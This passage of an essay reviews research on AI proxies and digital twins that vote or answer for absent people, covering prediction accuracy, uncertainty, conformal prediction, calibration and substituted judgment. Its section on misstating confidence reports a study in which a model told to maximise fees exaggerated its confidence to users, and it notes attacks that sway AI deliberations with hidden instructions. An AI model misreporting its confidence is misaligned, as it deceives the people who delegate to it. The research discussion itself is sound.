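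Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa can be very low despite high agreement when almost everyone makes the same choice. They put more trust in another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.96 for the first scenario and −0.01 for the last. An agreement of 96% is reassuring for a doctor who wants to know whether patients will get the treatment they want. But a principal thinking of appointing a proxy needs to know what it will do when she differs from other people, so she should care more about the five patients who refused, though five are too few to measure this well.

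### Early digital twins

Studies of digital twins have had the same difficulty with baselines. The best-known early twins came from Park and colleagues in 2024. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and the researchers put each full transcript of about 6,500 words into a language model's prompt. The resulting twins predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

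The 85% score is the share of a participant's answers that the agent matched, divided by the share she repeated when asked again. If she gave the same answer twice on 80% of the questions, an agent with a score of 85% would have matched 68% of her answers. This adjustment is fair because nobody can predict answers that change at random, but an agent still gets full credit for predicting answers that nearly everyone gives.

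For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset from 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. Language-model twins made from these answers were about 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, which is 88% of the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers. The held-back questions came largely from well-known psychology experiments, which may have been described in the model's training data. The study compared the twins with random guessing, but not with a model given only background details such as each person's age, sex and politics.

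A Brazilian voting study from the same period is closer to what Ana's proxy does, but it tested predictions about people whose choices the models had not been trained on. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 election. The policies came from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the other half's choices from their demographic details and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, and the models generally did better than a rule that always picks the policies of the candidate who shares the volunteer's political leaning.

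Every model had therefore seen the same 67 policies in training, and only the people were new. A proxy faces the reverse, because it knows its principal but must handle a new proposal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) later extended the approach to twins of Swiss political parties and studied how attackers can sway AI-run deliberations with hidden instructions. It doesn't test whether a citizen's twin can handle a policy that no one in the training data has judged.

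### Tests on questions outside the record

The most direct test so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, news and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. They gave each participant's digital twin that person's answers to the 500 earlier questions, then asked it the new ones. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so predicting 6 when the person says 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. For each question, they also measured how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

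| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using all those answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, and the difference from using demographics alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy scale also gives high scores to uninformed guesses. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always predicting 0.5 would score 0.75.

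The full record did improve the correlations, which are a better measure of whether the twins captured differences between individuals. But a correlation of about 0.2 explains only around 4% of the variation between people (the square of the correlation). A twin like this would be slightly better than chance at predicting which of two neighbours was more worried about sensors in their flats.

The low figure might simply reflect people answering at random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into four parts:

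answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's own reaction to this question + noise

A person with a general tendency might rate almost everything higher than other people do, while one who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro is reacting to particular questions. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences from noise. Stable reactions to particular questions made up 54.8% of the variation around the average answer, noise made up 38.8%, and general tendencies made up only 6.4%.

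The language model recovered about a tenth of that last part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so most of what the model missed was real and, in principle, predictable. In each of four datasets, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. This comparison slightly favours the average, because a proxy usually has no poll of other people to consult on a new proposal.

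The twins' predictions captured some of what distinguished one person from another. When the researchers swapped predictions between participants, the share of individual variation that the model explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing. However, more data and newer models did little to raise that share. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, and training two models on participants' answers made them worse at predicting individual variation. A simple statistical model explained two to three times as much of the variation using the same records, but it could also learn from other people's answers to each test question.

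A Dutch study found similar results using real survey histories. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave language models people's earlier answers to one-off surveys and had them predict later answers to different questionnaires, on topics such as health, work and politics. GPT-5.4 predicted the exact answer 47.8% of the time with no personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts about the person, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the survey history and the most closely related past answers. The best model reached 53.6%. Accuracy was lowest on questions where people disagreed most, and for people whose answers were unusual.

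A record helps most when it contains evidence close to the new question. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins predicted answers to a personality test almost as well from the most relevant parts of a person's record as from the whole record, and did worse with only demographic facts. In one of the datasets Ahn and colleagues studied, ten questions asked whether people supported particular policies. The individual reactions the model recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation on these questions and only 0.4 points on the 29 others, although people differed about as much on both sets.

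That is encouraging for voting proxies, but Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on others. The Twin-2K-500 records include people's party and ideology, which may be quite useful for predicting support for a familiar policy but much less useful for predicting responses to an unfamiliar political situation.

### What fills the gap

Peng and colleagues describe a twin in Bayesian terms. The language model starts with an expectation of how anyone would answer, and the record moves that expectation towards the particular person. A simple version is a weighted average:

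prediction = *w* × what the record suggests + (1 − *w*) × what the model expects of anyone

The weight *w* depends on how relevant the record is to the question. Suppose the model predicts that most people will rate their concern about a proposal at 4 out of 7, while Ana's record suggests 6. If the record is highly relevant and *w* is 0.75, the prediction is 5.5. If it is barely relevant and *w* is 0.1, the prediction is 4.2, and Ana's proxy gives nearly the same answer as everyone else's.

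A statistician who knew little about Ana would also move their predictions towards the average, because that keeps the expected error small. But the errors are larger for people who are far from the average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a personality test for 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a typical population. But the error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Two smaller models that read no posts had an average error of 0.47. The models in this study are old, but the low average error shows how easily a twin can look accurate without having learned much about the person.

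A model's default answers can also differ from what people think. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the average twin answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the average human answer, about as far off as a poll of ten people would be. The twins' answers were also closer to the answers the same model gave without personal information (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of their own humans (0.252). So when the principal's record doesn't cover a question, a proxy built on a language model is likely to give the model's default answer, which may not be the typical person's view either.

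Some of these defaults are far from human opinion. Zhang and Ma gave twins a classic test in which people decide whether to accept a vaccine that carries its own risk. About 45% of people typically refuse, but twins built on five different models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers showed less concern about the privacy of online targeting, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, than those of their human counterparts. If Ana's proxy falls back on such a default on the sensor proposal, it could understate how much she would mind an insurer having data from her home. Its vote would then lean towards yes because of the default rather than her own views.

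### Agents that sound alike

On Habermolt, a deliberation platform, many agents write opinions for absent people. Each user sets how often their agent should look for new deliberations. Besides writing an opinion, the agent ranks the statements that agents have proposed as possible common positions, and it can propose its own. The platform combines the rankings to pick a winner. If someone adds a statement later, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next has a chance to move it, which is an openly neutral default for a question the agent hasn't considered.

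A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent interviews the user about the topic before it writes anything. Opinions written after these interviews were less alike than those agents wrote on their own. Low and colleagues compared opinions within each deliberation using cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The average was 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic and 0.745 for the 766 that agents wrote on their own. In the most extreme case of similarity, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of them had a substantial memory of their users.

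Agents that users ran themselves were just as alike, with an average similarity of 0.747. These agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, so the sameness is probably not a quirk of one model. Opinions from agents with longer user profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of 0.15).

Low and colleagues caution that variety is an imperfect sign of faithful representation, since people may agree with each other, and that users with long profiles may be a narrower group. They can't tell whether the sameness comes from the interview, the choice of what to remember, the writing, or the agent's decision about which deliberations to join. There were only 33 interviews, and users who direct their agents to a topic may already have stronger or more unusual views on it. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if general knowledge about a person often reveals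 little about their views on a new topic, and asking a few questions about that topic reveals more.

Agents that choose films or pages to follow have related effects, but these depend on personalisation. In the first study of *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that each of 1,000 users already followed. The agents chose more popular pages than random picking would have. Both effects were small, at 0.21 standard deviations for agents given no information about the user and 0.08 for agents given a profile of the user.

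In a second study, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from a catalogue, and agents then chose from the same catalogue. Agents without personal information again made much more conventional choices than the people did. This time, the personalised agents, which worked from summaries of people's ChatGPT histories, made more unusual choices than the people did. Their choices for each person also covered a narrower range of tastes than the person's own, as if an agent picked only sad films for someone who had liked two of them.

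Unusual choices are of little use to a principal if they don't match the principal's own taste. People with eccentric taste were generally no more likely than others to get eccentric choices from their personalised agents. The exception was agents that had seen the person's actual choices in the same domain, such as other films from the same catalogue. These agents preserved the differences between people much better, but narrowed each person's range of choices even further.

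## How a proxy can tell that it is guessing

To choose sensibly between acting, abstaining and asking, Ana's proxy needs to estimate how much its record of her shows about her view of the sensor proposal. Habermolt's agents make a rough estimate of this kind when they decide whether to join a deliberation, but more precise methods exist.

### Torn principals and missing data

Suppose the proxy puts the chance that Ana would vote yes at 50%. She may have faced ten similar trades and accepted five, with no pattern the proxy can find. In that case she is torn, and the proxy has learned this about her. Or she may never have faced such a trade, and the proxy gives 50% because it has no evidence of how she would choose.

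Statisticians call the uncertainty about a torn principal aleatoric because it comes from variation in her own choices, and the uncertainty from a missing record epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) explains that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, while the traditional methods for declining to answer account only for aleatoric uncertainty. If Ana is torn, another ten votes would probably leave the forecast near 50%, but if her record is empty, a few answers could move it to 10% or 90%.

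A single confidence number does not show this difference. Predictive entropy, a common measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, is the same for every 50% forecast. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of such measures, lists this as a limitation.

A proxy can use both its total uncertainty and the epistemic part alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a system deciding which questions to leave unanswered should rank them by total uncertainty, since a wrong answer is equally wrong whatever its cause. Epistemic uncertainty is more useful for detecting unfamiliar questions, and the proxy can also use it to judge whether learning more about Ana would improve its prediction.

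### What past choices leave undetermined

A simple model shows how a long record can still leave a question open. Suppose each option has two features: *x*₁, the money it saves Ana, and *x*₂, the amount of data that leaves her flat. Her utility is a weighted sum of them:

*u*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ describe how much she cares about each feature, and the proxy has to learn them. When she compares options *a* and *b*, her choice depends on the difference in utility:

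*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂)

If both options release the same amount of data, the last term is zero and her choice gives no information about *w*₂. Past choices give information only about the weights of features that differed between the options.

To put numbers on this, suppose the proxy starts with independent normal distributions for the two weights, each with a variance of 1. It then makes nine observations of how strongly Ana prefers one option to another, where the two differ by one unit of savings and nothing else. Each observation equals *w*₁ plus random noise with a variance of 1. In this kind of model the reciprocals of the variances add up:

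1 / (new variance of *w*₁) = 1/1 + 9 × 1/1 = 10

The variance of *w*₁ therefore falls to 0.1, while that of *w*₂ stays at 1. Now a proposal arrives with features (0.6, 0.8). The variance of its predicted utility is

0.6² × 0.1 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.036 + 0.64 = 0.676

Before the proxy had observed anything, the variance was 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Nine observations have removed only about a third of the uncertainty about this proposal, though they would have removed 90% of it for a proposal that affected only savings. Ninety observations of the same kind would reduce the variance only to 0.644. Adding a single observation of how Ana values data to the original nine would reduce it to 0.356. These figures include only epistemic uncertainty. The noise in Ana's judgments is additional, and no amount of data removes it.

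Features that always vary together cause a related problem. Everything the vegetarian refused, for example, involved both killing an animal and eating its flesh. With the same starting assumptions, nine observations of that combination cut the variance of *w*₁ + *w*₂ from 2 to about 0.11. The variance of *w*₁ − *w*₂ stays at 2, so the proxy has learned nothing about which of the two she minds more.

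Assuming independent weights may somewhat overstate the proxy's uncertainty about Ana. If people who care about savings tend to care less about data, the proxy can use what it learns about one weight to estimate the other. With a correlation of 0.5 in either direction, the nine observations would lower the variance of *w*₂ to 0.775. But the correlation comes from other people, and it makes the proxy more confident even about principals who don't follow the usual pattern. The calculation also depends on a complete list of features. A proxy with no feature for data leaving the home would treat the sensor proposal as a simple saving and report very little uncertainty.

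Some personalised models explicitly estimate their uncertainty about each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) found that one such model had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.027 on a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers, compared with 0.084 for a standard preference model. On another dataset, it reduced the gap with 100 training examples per user, but not with 150. We would expect this if tracking uncertainty matters most when the model has few examples from a user.

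### Tests for a language model

A general language model with a record in its prompt has no table of weights to inspect, so its builder has to find the gaps by experiment. The most direct test is to run each question with and without the principal's record. If Ana's proxy gives a yes vote a 64% chance with her record and 63% without it, her record has contributed almost nothing and the prediction is the model's default.

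Many predictions would fail this test. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two language models descriptions of Americans who had answered the World Values Survey. Across more than 70,000 pairs of people and questions, the descriptions made little difference to most items but distorted the answers to a small subset of questions and for underrepresented groups. The record can therefore change a prediction without improving it.

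The results also vary from question to question. When Di Cursi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 fill in a whole personality questionnaire at once, reading the user's posts cut its average error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 points. In several of their other comparisons, the error was nearly the same with and without the posts. A proxy should therefore run the test on each question instead of relying on an average.

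An unchanged prediction may only mean that Ana agrees with the default. To check, the builder can replace her record with an invented one that has the opposite values. If the prediction still doesn't change, the model isn't connecting this sort of record to the question. The builder can also substitute a stranger's record, because good results for the cooperative as a whole would not show that the proxy can predict Ana's views. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that predictions could match a population's results perfectly even after being shuffled at random among its members.

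Rewording the question is another test. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) argues that a model's answer to a political or value question shows a stable view only if it stays the same when the question is reworded. It treats a failure under paraphrase as more serious than one caused by a change of spelling or format, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning fixed. If Ana's proxy votes yes to "licensing anonymised data" and no to "selling residents' data", it may be reacting to the phrasing. But the builder has to choose paraphrases carefully, since "anonymised" adds a fact that might properly change Ana's vote.

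The political scientist Andrew Hall met this difficulty on a small scale in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. Hall wrote up a personal philosophy of corporate governance with Claude and used it to instruct a voting agent. On a contested proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI business, the agent recommended the vote Hall would have cast, for Hall's own reasons. Hall then built a second agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises large investors on shareholder votes, and tested it on 35 real proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them, but small changes in wording, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often it agreed. Hall also found that people who write proposals can manipulate such agents.

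Hall recommends that AI companies build tools to alert users when a small change in framing flips a recommendation. This is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often such flips happen. It involved few proposals, and Hall doesn't report how much the agreement rate changed. The sensitivity appeared in the ISS imitation, not the personal delegate. The two phrases also express different values, so a faithful agent should probably respond to them differently.

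Other work has found more stability. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of the survey answers from each of 100 people and had them predict the rest. Small changes to the instruction to stay consistent made little difference, while telling the models to contradict the earlier answers made their predictions clearly disagree with the people's real answers. The experiment did not vary the survey questions.

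Repeating a question can also expose a guess. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that, on one survey, several established ways of simulating respondents with the model Qwen reached only 0.33 to 0.59 of the reliability of real people. A method that gave simulated people underlying predispositions reached 0.95. If Ana's proxy changes its vote between runs, the software, rather than Ana, could be the cause. A consistent vote is weaker evidence that the proxy reflects Ana's views, because a model's default answer can also be stable.

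The proxy's reasons can also help show whether it is guessing. The builder can require each reason to cite something the principal said or did, such as "Ana voted against hallway cameras", rather than a generalization like "residents value their privacy". If no reason meets this requirement, the proxy is guessing. Models can produce a plausible citation after settling on an answer, so the builder should also delete the cited item and run the question again. If the vote against cameras supports the prediction, removing it should change the probability. Even then, the proxy is only inferring Ana's view of sensors from her vote on cameras.

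Finally, the builder can compare several models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined the variation among one model's repeated answers with the disagreement between models. This identified unreliable answers better than the variation alone at nearly every level of caution. The models should answer separately. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a method designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when the model was shown other models agreeing on a wrong answer.

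Disagreement between models about what the principal would say is a sign that the proxy is guessing. Their agreement is weaker evidence that it knows the answer, because different models can share a default. For example, digital twins built on five models all accepted a risky vaccine far more often than people do, so agreement among those models would have been misleading.

### Recognising uncertainty and acting on it

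A model may detect that its evidence is weak and still act on it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a simulated user's preference is established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user's preference for savoury food becomes uncertain when they mention exploring local bakeries. Human annotators mostly wanted an assistant to act on an established preference. When a preference was uncertain, they wanted it to ask, check or offer alternatives.

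Eight models then responded to these conversations in two formats. When they chose among four prepared replies, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time for uncertain preferences. When they wrote their own replies, only 37% were suitable for uncertain preferences, compared with 83% for established ones. Their most common mistake was to act on the old preference anyway.

Explicit instructions and examples did not fix this. They tended to make the models more cautious everywhere, even where the preference was clear. In four models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, a simple classifier could identify the state of the evidence from that activity with about 80% accuracy, but this information seemed to have little influence on the reply. Training that rewarded models for using this information raised the share of suitable replies to 65.5%, from 55.5% with ordinary training.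 It would therefore be safer to have a separate program run the tests above and block the vote when they fail than to leave the decision to the model that writes the answer.

### Answering only when confidence is high

Such a program needs a confidence score and a threshold. Selective prediction is the method of answering only when the score is high enough. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines it using two functions: *f* produces an answer to question *x*, and *g* decides whether to release it. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those questions:

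coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

selective risk = E[loss | *g*(*x*) = 1]

For a yes-or-no vote, the loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose the proxy predicts 100 of Ana's past votes and gets 25 wrong, 15 of them among its 40 least confident predictions. If it answers only the other 60, its error rate falls from 25% to about 17% (10 out of 60). Plotting the error rate against coverage (the share of votes it answers) for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm abstaining does.

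Dropping low-confidence answers works well when the confidence score is good. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated AI systems' confidence on reasoning and agent tasks, and found that dropping the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. The most confident tenth of answers were right 98% of the time, compared with 28% for the least confident tenth.

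A confidence score that works on one set of questions can be much less useful on another. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models checked their own answers. Using these checks to choose which 80% of questions to answer cut one version of Qwen's error rate on a reasoning test from 36.9% to 27.1%. On a test of truthfulness, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple score did better, at 37.5%.

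The risk-coverage curve comes from Ana's old votes, so a score of 90% may not mean the same on a subject she has never voted on. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier work by Kamath and colleagues, who found that raw confidence can be unreliable when the subject changes. They trained a second model to predict errors, and it improved after seeing examples from outside the original subject. A builder can similarly hold back whole topics, such as every vote on security, and check how well the proxy's score predicts errors on them. This is a fairer test than holding back votes at random, but the next question may be more unusual than any topic in the record.

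### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is formally guaranteed to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual procedure needs questions whose correct answers are already known (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*).

Suppose the proxy has 19 of Ana's votes that it has not used for anything else. It scores its prediction of each vote as 1 minus the probability it gave to her actual answer, so a high score means a bad prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the 18th lowest, because 18 is 90% of 20, the number of votes plus one. If that score is 0.7, the proxy keeps every answer to a new question that it gives a probability of at least 0.3. A forecast of 85% yes and 15% no leaves only yes. A forecast of 55% to 45% leaves both answers, and the proxy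 has grounds to abstain or ask.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, including those where the set contains both answers and can't be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 50 have sets with both answers and 50 have sets with one, and that 10 of the single answers are wrong. The sets contain Ana's vote 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but a proxy that votes only when the set has one answer is wrong on 10 of the 50 votes it casts, or 20%.

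A more basic limitation is that the guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning the new question could just as well have been one of the old ones. An unconsidered question usually breaks this condition. Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on multiple-choice exam questions in 17 subjects, setting the threshold on one subject and checking it on another. For every model, some of the 272 pairings fell well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half missed it.

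Their remedy gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. It improved coverage most where the standard method had done worst, but it also made the sets of answers somewhat larger. It needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers, and a cooperative's proxy that sees its first proposal about sensor data has only one. If the relation between the model's probabilities and the right answers changes sharply with the subject, the old questions contain little useful information however the proxy weights them.

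### How well confidence matches accuracy for individuals

Most of this research uses questions with fixed correct answers. A person's choices are noisier, so even a good proxy will often be unsure. The predictions it makes with 70% confidence should come true about 70% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, measured models' calibration error using data from a news site in Luxembourg. They gave the models 3 to 71 of a user's earlier likes and dislikes of other people's comments and had them predict the next one. The test covered 783 users and 13,759 predictions. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged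 the gaps, weighting each by its group's size.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B, untrained for the task | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained for the task | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The untrained model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and counting the user's past likes gave better predictions than the model did. A smaller version of the model was less accurate but better calibrated, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide. Training on other users' reactions nearly eliminated the calibration error and made the model's confidence a better indicator of whether it was right.

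Low calibration error doesn't show that a model can predict a particular person's reactions. In this dataset 61% of reactions were likes, so a model that gave every comment a 61% chance of a like would be very well calibrated but useless for telling users apart. The trained model did better, with accuracy well above 61%. But it had learned from 57,185 reactions on the same site, and its test users were reacting to the same kind of material. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether its calibration would hold on unfamiliar data, the case that matters most for a question the principal never considered. They also tested only one family of small models.

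A twin can be corrected to some extent even on a question that nobody has answered yet. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) learns how twins' answers differ from people's on earlier questions and applies the correction to a new one. Its best method improved on uncorrected twins in every setting tested. But it works only if the twins already carry some information about the people they represent, so it can't help where the model's default has replaced the person entirely.

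### When misstating confidence pays

Even when a proxy's confidence score is accurate, the proxy may also have a reason to misreport it. A company that earns a fee for each vote its agent casts gains when users believe the agent is sure. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a two-round game. In each round, the agent learns its true chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

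Complete honesty is not stable in this game. If the user trusted every report, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after reporting high confidence, so an agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation. An agent can also understate its confidence to avoid delegation, which hides evidence about its ability and protects its chance of a fee in the next round. In the model, this understatement can happen only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

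The researchers then put OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's position. They told it that it was a "strategic" agent that should maximise its fees, and they gave it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence 56% of the time when that chance was 15%, but low confidence on less than 2% of tasks where the chance was 85%.

The agent also exaggerated its confidence on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it, where the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also fell by about half. For the version with known chances, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who trusted the distorted reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. She would still lose most of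 that even if she knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

The experiment shows that one model exaggerates when its instructions reward it for doing so. It doesn't show that ordinary proxies do this unprompted. Still, a developer can create similar incentives without writing them into a prompt, for example by training an agent to keep users engaged. An agent whose developer penalises visible mistakes might learn to call easy questions uncertain, and then abstain or ask far more often than its principal wants. A principal is better protected if someone other than the proxy's provider computes the confidence score. They would base it on how much the proxy's predictions change when it doesn't have her record, and how accurately it predicts votes she has cast herself.

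## Whether there is an answer the principal would have given

Every measure of a proxy's confidence compares its predictions with correct answers. The record contains the correct answers for Ana's old votes, but she never voted on the sensor proposal. The correct answer there should be the vote she would have cast if she had considered it. There may be no such vote, because her vote could depend on when and how she came to consider the proposal.

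### What "would have chosen" leaves open

Medical ethicists face this problem with substituted judgment, the standard that a surrogate should choose as the patient would if competent. *What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, 2007) argues that the standard, as usually stated, gives surrogates little or no guidance because it doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what else to imagine about her outlook and circumstances.

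Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, suggests several ways to fill the gap. The surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when last competent, or when she was most capable. The surrogate could also ask what would be in character for her, or what she would decide under favourable conditions, such as being well informed and having thought the matter through.

These versions can give different answers. Ana usually reads the cooperative's notices on her phone on the bus, where she might see "lower fees" and vote yes. If she spent an evening with the insurer's contract, she might find a clause she disliked and vote no. If a pipe had just burst in the flat above, she might welcome sensors. Even if a proxy could predict her vote perfectly in each situation, those predictions would not determine which vote it should cast.

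Researchers who study surrogates' accuracy assume that the right answer is whatever the patient told an interviewer, and they score surrogates' predictions against it. Broström and Johansson argue that such studies can't show that surrogates make bad substituted judgments. In their view, as Broström summarises it, the standard should be the patient's decision under favourable conditions, which surrogates might identify better than they predict interview answers. They have a fair point about what the studies measure, but their standard would be risky for a proxy. If the target were Ana's vote after ideal reflection, a company whose agent voted against her wishes could always claim that she would have changed her mind.

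Other philosophers have tried to make the question more definite or to replace it. Andersson and Johansson, in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, describe a patient who is competent, fully informed, and aware of both her past preferences and exactly what living with each outcome would be like. This specifies how much she knows, but not her mood or how she is asked. Egonsson (2010), in *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard*, proposes that surrogates infer what the patient actually thought about the decision. This avoids the imaginary choice, but it can't help when the principal never considered the question and so had no view to infer.

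*Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) offers a more useful replacement, in which the surrogate chooses whatever best promotes the life the patient valued and treats "what would she have chosen?" as a rule of thumb for finding it. In their example, an unconscious patient who always refused injections needs intravenous antibiotics. The surrogate has a strong reason to refuse the drugs if her objection to needles was religious, but her past refusals are no reason to withhold them if they came from a fear she regretted and could never overcome.

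This approach allows more than one correct answer. Phillips and Wendler point out that a person's values rarely determine which of five favourite restaurants to visit, and that several treatments may fit a patient's values equally well. A surrogate may then choose any of them. Ana's case is harder than choosing a restaurant because her options differ in ways that matter to her. She may value both a cheap home and a private one without ever having decided how much of one she would give up for the other.

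### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have found that even a competent person answering for herself can give conflicting answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal:

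safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

riskier bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

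Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people choosing between bets look mainly at the chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough. The bets in this experiment were hypothetical, but later experiments with real money also found reversals. A proxy that learned accurately from one of these students' choices would keep the safer bet, while one that learned accurately from her prices would keep the riskier one.

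Slovic later called such preferences constructed, meaning that people work them out as they answer. In political science, Converse reached a related conclusion about opinion surveys in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers asked them whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed their answers, but answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

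Critics of Converse replied that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who did have views. Zaller took a middle position in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that most people hold many partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On this account, Ana's dislike of cameras and her worry about fees would both be real, but they would not yet determine how she would vote.

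*Patient participation in palliative care decisions*, an ethnographic study, found that most patients came to consultations without preferences among the treatment options and seemed not to have expected the decisions they faced. They formed preferences by discussing the options with staff. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* distinguishes values, such as risk aversion, from preferences among particular options. Values are fairly stable, while preferences depend on context and people construct them as they learn more.

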